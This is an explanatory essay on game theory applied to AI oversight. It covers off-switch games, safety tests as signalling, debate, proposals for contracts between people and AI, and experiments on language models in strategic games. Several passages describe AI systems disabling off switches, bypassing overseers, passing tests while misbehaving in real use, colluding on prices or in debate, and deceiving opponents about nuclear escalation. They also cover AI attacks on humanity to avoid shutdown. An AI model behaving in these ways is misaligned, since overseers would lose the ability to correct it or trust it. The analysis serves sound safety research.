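- **Acting:** 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10.
- **Switching itself off:** 0.
- **Deferring to a person who never errs:** 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30.

The robot defers because the person will block the action if and only if it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or harmful. This holds even if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good. If a good action is worth 50, a harmful one −50 and a blocked one 0, acting is worth 49 on average and deferring 49.5.

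Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability x. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − x and a bad one with probability x, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 50(1 − x) − 0.4 × 50x = 30 − 50x.

Deferring is worth more than the 10 from acting only while x, the chance that the person is wrong, is below 0.4. For the robot that is 99% sure, x must be below 0.01. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot defers only to someone who is wrong less often than its own best guess. A more capable system may therefore have less reason to defer, since its best guess will be wrong less often. Sometimes we want this, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give its passenger an off switch.

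Their own model of human error is more forgiving than a fixed x. The person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a higher β means a less reliable person. With β at 20, she makes the wrong choice about 8% of the time when 50 is at stake and 44% of the time when only 5 is at stake. Most of her mistakes are therefore cheap ones. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

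σ²R − |μ|C,

where R is how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, on average, and C is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty (σ²) favours deferring, and a strong opinion about the action in either direction (|μ|) counts against it.

#### What the result assumes

The most important assumption is that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the person. Suppose it instead valued the action at 50, whatever the action was worth to the person. Acting would then give it 50, while deferring to a person who never errs would give it 0.6 × 50 = 30, so it would disable the switch. The theorem shows how a system with the right goal would act, but it doesn't explain how to give a system that goal.

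The robot must also be uncertain of the action's value and treat the person's decision as evidence about it. If it were certain, it would gain nothing by deferring even to a perfect judge, and would lose by deferring to an imperfect one. If it thought that people pressed the switch at random, it would never do better by waiting than by choosing for itself. The game also gives the robot no other way to learn what the person wants. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn from that source instead and then decide alone.

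Designers can't simply make a system as uncertain as possible, because an underconfident system is ineffective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss of effectiveness grows when a robot has more actions to choose from, which suggests that oversight will be harder to maintain in systems that do more complicated work.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes another way to get an AI to defer to people. The AI chooses between acting and asking, and it learns from rewards when to ask, so it doesn't have to be uncertain about what people want. This is closer to how companies train models, but it relies on the rewards being right.

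### When each side has private information

In the original game, only the robot lacks information. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this explicit by adding a first move in which chance sets the value of the action and only the person learns that value. In practice, an AI system will often know things that the person overseeing it doesn't.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that this can stop even a well-meaning AI from deferring to a perfectly rational person. In their example, an AI has some code for deleting a person's files. The person knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

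| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer has version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer has version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person should say no if she has version 1.0 and yes if she has version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI asks only about version 2.0 code and runs version 1.0 code without asking, which at worst loses 1. When the AI asks, the person now knows it has version 2.0 code, so she can refuse if that code would crash her computer.

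An AI can ask less often when the person knows more. Garber and colleagues show this in a variant with three versions (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0). When the person knows only the first digit of her version, the AI always asks. When she knows the full number, the AI does best to ask about one type of code and run the other without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the person has less control. Letting the AI send a short message can also make it defer less, though if it can tell the person everything it has seen, it can always defer without any loss. Bypassing the person therefore isn't proof of bad aims, since an AI that is trying to help may do it too. But a developer who rewards only good results may be training the AI to bypass people.

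The two sides can also fail because they don't know how to interpret each other. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) imagines a warehouse robot about to grab an item from a high shelf. The grab is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. The robot's sensors show that the shelf is damaged. The operator can't see this and puts the chance of damage at 30%, so she expects the grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

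Asking her lowers the payoff by 100, and the robot doesn't know how much she cares about safety. If she would treat a question as routine and approve the grab anyway, the robot has no reason to ask, and the shelf collapses even though the robot's aims and sensors are not at fault. If they both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she will stop it if she cares enough about safety. Tong's robot puts the chance of that at 50%, so asking about a damaged shelf raises the average payoff by 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320. If the two work together for long enough, the operator can learn what a question means from accidents or from the robot's earlier questions.

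### What does passing a safety test show?

A robot that shares its operator's goals has no reason to mislead her, but a developer testing a new model can't assume that they share goals. The test is therefore a signalling problem, in which one player knows something (here, whether the model is safe) and the other has to infer it from behaviour.

Passing is informative only if an unsafe model would pass less often than a safe one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is unsafe, and a safe model would pass 95% of the time.

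| Chance that an unsafe model passes | Chance that a model is unsafe after passing |
|---|---|
| **10%** | 3% |
| **30%** | 7% |
| **60%** | 14% |
| **95%** | 20% |

In the last row the developer has learned nothing, however difficult the test looked.

Repeating a test can weaken it. Suppose an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing, and after each failure the developer makes a small change that doesn't affect the underlying problem and tries again. If the attempts are independent, the model has an 83% chance of passing within five attempts. A model that passes this way has a 17% chance of being unsafe, compared with 7% for a model that passes a single attempt. Readers of the results would therefore want to know how many versions failed.

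An unsafe model that plans ahead also has a reason to pass a safety test. If it values its release at 100 and would gain 10 by misbehaving during the test, it will give up the 10 and behave well, as a safe model would. Good behaviour distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones only if an unsafe model would gain more from misbehaving than from being released, or if it doesn't know that its release is at stake.

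Tests can influence a model that can't tell them from real use. Suppose it gains 10 by misbehaving in real use and loses 100 by misbehaving in a test. If more than about 9% of the situations it faces are tests, it does better to behave well in all of them. The tests then deter misconduct, as random tax audits do, but they don't reveal which models are unsafe. If the model can tell the difference, as recent models often can, it can behave well in tests and still misbehave in real use, so the tests don't deter misconduct either.

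### Debate as a designed game

Another approach is to give two AI systems opposing interests, so that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 and called it debate. Two models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Debate is an example of mechanism design, since its rules are meant to make honesty the winning strategy.

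Debate is a zero-sum game, so one side's gain is the other's loss. If the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and j is the chance that the judge sides with an honest debater against a dishonest one, the honest debater expects j − (1 − j) = 2j − 1. Two debaters of the same kind expect 0 each. If j is 0.7, honesty earns 0.4 against a liar and lying earns −0.4 against an honest opponent, so honesty is dominant. If j is 0.4, lying is dominant. The winner is whoever persuades the judge, so debate favors honesty only if a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

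The theoretical argument that it is harder is that a debate narrows the dispute. A judge who couldn't check a proof of a thousand steps may be able to check the one step that the debaters disagree about. Irving and his co-authors compared this with results in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge who can make only quick checks can verify answers to problems in the class NP with one model's help. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger.

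The main theoretical limit arises because real debaters aren't perfect. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano called it the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater may present a thousand-step argument with one false step that neither side can find. Its honest opponent can say that the conclusion looks wrong, but if it has to challenge a step at random, it has a 0.1% chance of picking the false one. Otherwise the judge checks a sound step and sides with the dishonest debater. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a form of debate in which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, as long as the argument isn't too sensitive to small errors in the estimated probabilities of its steps.

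Experiments give debate some support. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. With debate, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without it, and AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate helped weaker AI judges when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics. Debate may therefore be better at conveying evidence the judge can't see than at making up for the judge's weaker reasoning, and supervising a superhuman system would require both. The debaters in these experiments were also much weaker than the models of late 2026.

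Debate, like other schemes in which one AI system checks another, also fails if the two systems collude. The game is zero-sum only if the debaters have no goal other than winning.

### Contracts between people and AI systems

Tests and debates are meant to catch or prevent bad aims. Salib and Goldstein ask what would happen if people failed at this and had to live with capable systems whose goals differed from theirs. Their starting point is this game, with the AI's payoff first:

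| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

People and an AI each choose whether to attack the other. People can attack by shutting down, retraining or completely controlling the AI, and the AI can attack by permanently disempowering people. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes people towards attacking, because an AI is its owner's property. For example, a company whose model shares 40% of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80%. The company gets the benefit of the replacement, while everyone shares the danger that the old model will resist.

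They acknowledge that the game could instead be a stag hunt or chicken, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Their conclusion that conflict is the default therefore depends on the payoffs they assumed.

The obvious solutions don't work in this game. Threatening to punish the AI adds little deterrence, because it already expects people to shut it down. A treaty not to attack each other is unenforceable, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

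Giving the AI a right not to be deleted works only for some payoffs. Under such a right, people could still make the AI work for them but would have to treat it better. If they transfer 1,500 of their 5,000 to it, the AI gets more by obeying than the 1,000 it would get by rebelling, and people keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if the total is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer satisfies both sides, because the AI needs at least 1,000 and people need at least 3,000. Since the right leaves people with less, the AI also has reason to fear that they will withdraw it.

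Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. A court can enforce a small bargain like this, and both sides gain from it. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful attack, so peace can be an equilibrium.

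#### How much trade would be enough?

The figure of 1,667 makes peace look easier than it is. Past trades don't restrain anyone, because a player can keep the proceeds and attack afterwards. Peace therefore lasts only while future trades are worth more than attacking.

The calculation also leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades required. But if each trade is worth δ times the one before it, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. With one trade a day, each side would have to value next year's trades at least 80% as much as this year's. With one a week, it would have to be at least 97%. More frequent or more valuable trades would make this condition easier to meet, and Salib and Goldstein expect many billions of agreements.

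Even then the game is a stag hunt, as they point out, so each side must also trust the other. If peace is worth 5,001, an AI should keep the peace only when it is at least 99.9% sure that people will too. That threshold falls to 50% if peace is worth 6,000, and to 17% if it is worth 10,000. Trade therefore makes peace likely only if it is worth much more than an attack.

Some evidence suggests that trade has this effect among people. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in that experiment could copy itself or expected to become vastly more capable than the other.

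#### What if the AI becomes much stronger?

An AI with property could buy computing power or weapons and later attack from a stronger position. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make a difference only for systems of moderate power. People can control weaker systems anyway, and a system strong enough to win while losing almost nothing could attack with or without rights. For systems in between, conflict without rights is "practically assured" in their model, so at worst rights delay it.

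Delaying a conflict can increase the danger, though. Suppose people would have a 50% chance of losing a conflict now, but would be certain to lose one after the AI had grown rich. Granting rights then reduces the danger only if peace has a better than 50% chance of lasting. If conflict now isn't nearly certain, that chance must be even higher. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as bans on self-improvement without human oversight and on investing in weapons. An AI with property would have something to lose by breaking these rules. The two also suggest defences that would make an attack riskier for the AI, including an off switch that works only some of the time.

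Unequal power also affects the terms of peace. In another of their examples, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each expects 40% from fighting and should accept any peace that gives it more. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, it expects 72% from war and people expect 8%. Peace is still possible, but it would give people between 8% and 28%. If people foresee this shift, they have reason to attack while the chances are even and they can still expect 40%. Growth from trade could remove that reason. If trade doubled total resources, 28% of the new total would be worth more than 40% of the old one, but if people's share were only 8%, resources would have to grow fivefold to match what they could expect from attacking early.

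Lasting trade also requires people to have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a job if your own time is valuable enough. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her taxes in half an hour gives up $500 by doing them herself, so she should pay a slower accountant $300. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers. But if the AI is short of energy, which people need to live, it may do better to take the energy and do the work itself. Comparative advantage therefore doesn't guarantee that people can earn enough to live on, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if human labour loses its value.

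#### Who would enforce the contracts?

A court can make a company pay an AI, or an AI pay a company, only while the state is stronger than both. Once it no longer is, sceptics could say, law will matter only as long as the stronger side finds it convenient, as some scholars say of international law. Salib and Goldstein answer that judges, police and company managers mostly follow the law, and that in a stag hunt a law can help even without force behind it. By granting AI systems rights, people would show that they value trade and expect to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to privacy or to copy themselves, because secrecy makes it harder to judge an opponent's strength, and a large group of coordinated copies could upset the balance of power.

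Salib and Goldstein's game treats people as a single player, but the companies that own AI systems have interests of their own. Under current law, a company keeps everything its AI earns. If the AI could own property and choose its customers, the company might lose most of that income, so it has reason to oppose the change even if people as a whole would be safer. Salib and Goldstein don't expect companies to give unwanted models bank accounts voluntarily. They want governments to start changing the law now, because legal change is slow and unlikely to come in time if it begins only when a conflict is close.

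## How do AI models behave in strategic games?

People are starting to let AI models negotiate, set prices and advise governments, so it matters how the models play. Researchers have tested language models in games against people, fixed strategies and other models. The results vary greatly between models, and often depend on how a game is described.

### Advice in high-stakes dilemmas

Each scenario in *GT-HarmBench* is a story about an AI risk, with the structure of a standard game. The researchers started with 1,612 entries in MIT's AI Risk Repository and used GPT-5.1 to pick out the 604 that involve several parties, write stories about them and grade the stories. The current version keeps 1,535 stories and puts the overall success rate at 61%. An ICLR 2026 conference version had 2,009 stories and put the rate at 62%. The figures below come from the current version.

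In one story, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or deploy them quickly, while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 advised accepting the limits, while Grok 4.1 Fast advised deployment. Fifteen models each advised both sides of every story separately. A model succeeded if its two answers gave the two sides the highest possible total payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma, a model that answered at random would succeed 25% of the time.

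| Game | Scenarios | Average success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 490 | 47% | 2% to 98% |
| **Chicken** | 379 | 77% | 36% to 92% |
| **Stag hunt** | 317 | 57% | 20% to 85% |
| **Coordination** | 180 | 80% | 50% to 92% |
| **Battle of the sexes** | 141 | 47% | 23% to 68% |

In a coordination game, the players only need to make the same choice. In the battle of the sexes, they also want to match, but they prefer different options. The other 28 scenarios involve no conflict, and nearly every model got all of them right.

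Theory predicts some of these failures. An adviser who cared only about the client would always recommend defection in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, such an adviser could recommend cooperation, yet GPT-5.2 recommended it to both sides only 31% of the time. More capable models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63% of all scenarios and the much older GPT-4o in 76%.

The stories themselves make models more cooperative. In prisoner's dilemmas and chicken, adding numerical payoffs to the stories made models reach an equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often and the best joint outcome 10.6 points less often. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the numbers, models chose the equilibrium in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas.

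*GT-HarmBench* also tested five remedies from mechanism design on six of the models. A trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side worked best, raising the success rate by 31 points. (Earlier versions of the paper put the largest gain at 18 points.) Binding contracts added only 3 points, and in chicken they raised crashes from 6% to 38%. The prompt told each driver that the other would swerve, and models often went straight, which is the best response to a driver who will swerve.

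These remedies existed only as extra sentences in the prompt, so the results show how models react to a description of a mediator or contract. A real one might work better or worse.

### Models as companies in an AI race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026) uses a race in which a model can respond to what a rival does, which it can't do when it gives a single piece of advice. Two companies choose Safe or Unsafe over many rounds and see each other's past moves. Safe moves a company forward one step, while Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps and also gives a higher payoff in that round. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

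Before collecting the prize of 100, the winner risks losing everything it has earned. The chance of this is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner that chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine has a 40% chance of ending up with nothing. The loser gets no prize but keeps its earnings from the rounds.

These rules make a little cheating attractive even when the maximum risk is 90%. Two companies that are always Safe expect 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds, it wins the whole prize and has only a 10% chance of losing everything, so it expects 0.9 × 110.4, or about 99. But a rival that copies the Unsafe move in the next round can catch up, so a company that expects this has less reason to cheat.

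Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had already run this race experiment with people, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They analysed data from 338 participants, who faced a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The results supported neither of the predictions the researchers had made beforehand: that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, would predict their choices.

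When Domingos and Han then explored the data, they found that the rival's last move predicted a player's choice best. If a player had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The evidence that falling behind causes recklessness is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests, and confirming the effect would require a new experiment.

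For the comparison with people, seven models each played 30 races against copies of themselves. This table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% |
| **People** | 56% |
| **Three Gemini models** | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano nearly matches people's average but plays differently. In statistical modeling of players' choices, the rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied much more than the models. Eleven patterns of play were common in the first five rounds. People used all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 player used one of just two.

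Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when the maximum risk was high. This is good play for the pair, because two companies that each stick to one choice do better with Unsafe only when the maximum risk is below about 13%. The Gemini models also chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, but the drop was much smaller. Gemini 3 Flash still chose Unsafe 54% of the time when the maximum risk was 90%.

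The researchers also ran races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies, but the payoffs also changed with that number, so these results don't isolate the effect of extra rivals on how dangerous a race is.

### Retaliation, last rounds and deadlines

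In repeated games, a player's response to a defection matters as much as its first move. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, play 1,224 games of ten rounds each. The models were already old when the results appeared.

GPT-4 started a prisoner's dilemma by cooperating, but after its partner defected once, it never cooperated again, even when the partner cooperated in every later round. This strategy is the grim trigger described earlier. Against such a partner, GPT-4 scored 10 points a round instead of the 8 it would have got by cooperating, but the pair's combined score was 10 instead of 16. When the prompt mentioned that players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperating after a defection.

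GPT-4 did worse in the battle of the sexes. Its partner alternated between the two options, as people often do, but GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time. When the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move, though, it was right from the fifth round on. When they asked for a prediction before each choice, GPT-4 started alternating too. In an experiment with 195 people, prompting GPT-4 this way improved people's scores in the battle of the sexes but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

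In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 newer models on 38 games. The paper gives a total of 51,906 trials, although its two sets of experiments add up to about 57,900. The models behaved much alike in games of competition and coordination, but in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

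The comparison isn't entirely fair because the models faced different opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 and eight other advanced models played only against fixed strategies, such as always defecting, with one trial for each combination. The other 16 models, including GPT-5 Nano, also played each other. But different opponents can't explain most of the gap, because after an opponent had just cooperated, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1% of the time, compared with 92.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

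Newer models from the same company can behave very differently from older ones. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. A business that replaces its negotiating agent with the latest version could therefore get a much less cooperative one without noticing.

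All the models knew that the tenth round was the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. People usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may just not apply last-round reasoning here. An average over all ten rounds would hide this difference between the models.

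Deadlines had an even larger effect in a simulation of nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 crises totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders publicly announced what they intended to do and privately chose their actual move. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

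Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose one of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaces a leader's choice with a more extreme one to imitate accidents.

In crises without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, and some still did on the turn when GPT-5.2 attacked. The change in GPT-5.2's behavior is roughly what the theory of repeated games would predict, because a side that is about to lose on a known last turn gains nothing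 more from a reputation for restraint. But the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features.

Claude did what it had publicly announced 84% of the time when little was at stake, but once a crisis had reached the nuclear level, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had said they would be. An opponent that trusted Claude because of its early record would have badly underestimated its later aggression. People who judge a model by how it behaves in minor matters could make the same mistake.

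### Sharing a fishery

Other experiments involve more than two players. In GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, a group of models shares a renewable resource such as a fishery. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a version in which a lake holds up to 100 units of fish. In each of 12 rounds, the players secretly choose their catches, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 units. If fewer than 5 units remain, the stock collapses.

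If five players each take 10 units from a lake of 100, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, so each player can catch 120 units over 12 rounds. If one player takes 60 in the first round while the others take 10, the lake is empty and that player ends with 60. Overfishing yields more than restraint only when fewer than six rounds remain, so even a selfish player should hold back early in the game if the others do.

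Most groups of models in GovSim nevertheless destroyed the resource, as *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. That explanation fits the numbers above, at least for groups that fail in the first few rounds. It also suggests models with better reasoning could avoid many of these collapses without becoming less selfish.

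In GovSim, players can talk between rounds, and the researchers can tell a player what would happen if everyone took as much as it plans to take. *Theory of Scene* removes both forms of help, so players have to coordinate using only the record of past catches.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five models could also write rules for the fishery, as short computer programs, and vote on them. Some fisheries couldn't support all five players. The models readily drafted rules that would have saved the group by removing a member, but almost never passed them. This is a failure if judged by whether the group survives, but many people would be more worried by models that voted to expel each other without hesitation.

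### High prices without an agreement

Sellers who all keep their prices high are in the same position as two labs that both choose Careful. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning programs can arrive at high prices on their own, and the software at German petrol stations may have done so. Fish and colleagues later asked whether language models would do the same.

According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues were looking for what they call autonomous collusion, meaning prices above the competitive level that arise from AI or learning algorithms that nobody designed to collude. *Draining the Energy Commons* cites the work of Fish and colleagues as evidence that language models can reach such outcomes. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers and again found prices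 above the Nash equilibrium in both.

Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models with a memory of earlier rounds ran firms that sold several products. The firms came to specialise in different products without exchanging messages.

Collusion between AI agents is a problem for competition law, which normally looks for an agreement. It may soon become a practical problem, since Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares. But most experiments make collusion easier than it would be in a real market, because the sellers are nearly identical. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when some sellers are less patient than others.

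In the repeated two-lab game, cooperation requires both players to have a discount factor of at least 0.4. If two sellers playing this game have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3, the impatient seller will undercut however patient its rival is. A market where competing firms use different models with different instructions may therefore be safer than one where they all use the same pricing service.

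### What do such games show?

A model that cooperates in one experiment may not cooperate in another. GPT-5 Nano was the least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models, but in *GT-HarmBench* it recommended cooperation to both sides in 49% of prisoner's dilemmas, slightly above average, and was the most cautious of the seven models in the AI race. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56% of the time in Affonso's games but recommended cooperation to both sides in only 9% of *GT-HarmBench*'s prisoner's dilemmas. These figures can all be right because the games differ in length, wording and scoring. None of them reliably predicts what a model would do in a real negotiation.

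#### Recognising the game

Models are trained on many texts about game theory, so they may recognise a textbook game and give the textbook answer. The 91% rate of equilibrium play in bare prisoner's dilemmas is consistent with this, but a model that worked out the answer would play the same way. Akata and colleagues replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with arbitrary letters, as did Affonso. This makes the game harder to recognise, but the payoffs can still identify it. Affonso's main prisoner's dilemma uses 5, 3, 1 and 0, which appear in many textbooks.

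Realistic stories make a game harder to recognize, but not impossible. Two people read 30 of the *GT-HarmBench* stories without the payoffs and agreed on which game it was in 26 of them, so a capable model can probably recognize the games too.

A model might also realise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. *GT-HarmBench* used another model to look for signs of this in the written reasoning of ten models, and found them in 0.34% of cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

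#### Wording and understanding

If a model responds to payoffs, changing the labels shouldn't affect its choices. GPT-4's refusal to forgive mostly persisted when Akata and colleagues changed the order of the options, their names, and whether the payoffs were points, dollars or coins. In nearly every version, GPT-4 and its partner cooperated in at most 10% of rounds.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that *Humans Are More Diverse* examined closely, did much worse. The paper presented the same race to it through eight stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. The rate of Unsafe choices varied by as much as 34 points between stories when P meant Safe, but did not vary when Q meant Safe.

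The same model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out how a round had changed the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. We can't learn much about strategy from a model that doesn't know where it stands in the race, so the researchers recommend testing comprehension before interpreting any choices. They ran the full set of questions only on Qwen2.5-7B, so we don't know how well the seven models in the main comparison understood the race.

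A model's instructions can affect its choices more than the game does. In the AI race, the researchers added a sentence to the instructions describing the head of the company. Changing that description from the most cautious to the most daring raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to Unsafe choices. A company that uses a model as an agent should therefore test it with the instructions it will have in use, and test it again after each update.

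#### Copies as opponents

Many of these experiments have a model play against itself. Two copies share the same habits, so they can coordinate without any strategic reasoning. In *GT-HarmBench*'s coordination games, models tended to pick the option listed first, and shuffling the options lowered success by 10.5 points. Across all the games, success was 6 points lower on average when different models played each other than when a model played itself.

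Researchers sometimes have a good reason to use copies of one model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) builds each GovSim team from a single model so that differences in ability don't affect the results. But if five copies all overestimate how fast fish breed, their errors shouldn't be counted as five independent mistakes. Copies will also interact outside experiments when many customers use the same model. If they know they are copies, they may have reasons to cooperate that other players lack. The theory of program equilibrium explores this possibility.

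Matches between different models, as in Affonso's experiments with 16 of the models, are a better guide than matches between copies of one model to how systems from competing companies would interact. Matches against people are also useful, because a strategy that works with a copy may fail with a person who expects to take turns.

#### Cooperation with whom?

Cooperation between two players can harm other people. *GT-HarmBench* scores an outcome by the two players' total payoff and leaves out everybody else. Suppose two sellers each gain 20 by keeping prices high and their customers lose 60. The sellers' combined payoff rises by 40, so this kind of scoring would count price-fixing as a success, even though sellers and customers together are 20 worse off. *GT-HarmBench* also tries two other measures, which give more weight to fairness between the players, and the three measures agree in 90%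 of scenarios. But all three count only the two players, so their agreement doesn't address harm to anyone else.

The same issue arises when one AI system checks another's work. A better benchmark would include the payoffs of customers, supervisors and the public in its scores. It would also need some scenarios where refusing a deal is the right choice, so that a model couldn't get a perfect score by agreeing to everything.

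## What if players can read each other's code?

In the two-lab example, Lab B would gain by binding itself to copy whatever Lab A does, but A has no reason to believe a bare promise, because B's intentions are hidden and can change. Software could make the promise believable. B could show A an exact copy of a program, then let that program make the decision, leaving B no chance to reconsider.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that no player gains by replacing only their own program.

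Suppose both labs submit the same program, which plays Careful if the other program's text is identical to its own and Fast otherwise. The texts match, so both labs are Careful and each gets 50. If Lab A submits anything else, Lab B's program plays Fast and A gets at most 20. Neither lab gains by changing its program, even though they play only once. Going Fast would still be better against a rival whose action was fixed, but A can't change its own action without changing the text that B's program reads.

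Both labs submitting "always be Fast" is also an equilibrium, and there are many others. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by each choosing at random with set probabilities, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. For the labs, that minimum is 20. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible, but the cooperation need not be fair. For example, both labs could submit a program under which Lab A goes Fast 40% of the time and Lab B is always Careful. A expects 58 and B only 24, but B would get at most 20 by submitting anything else.

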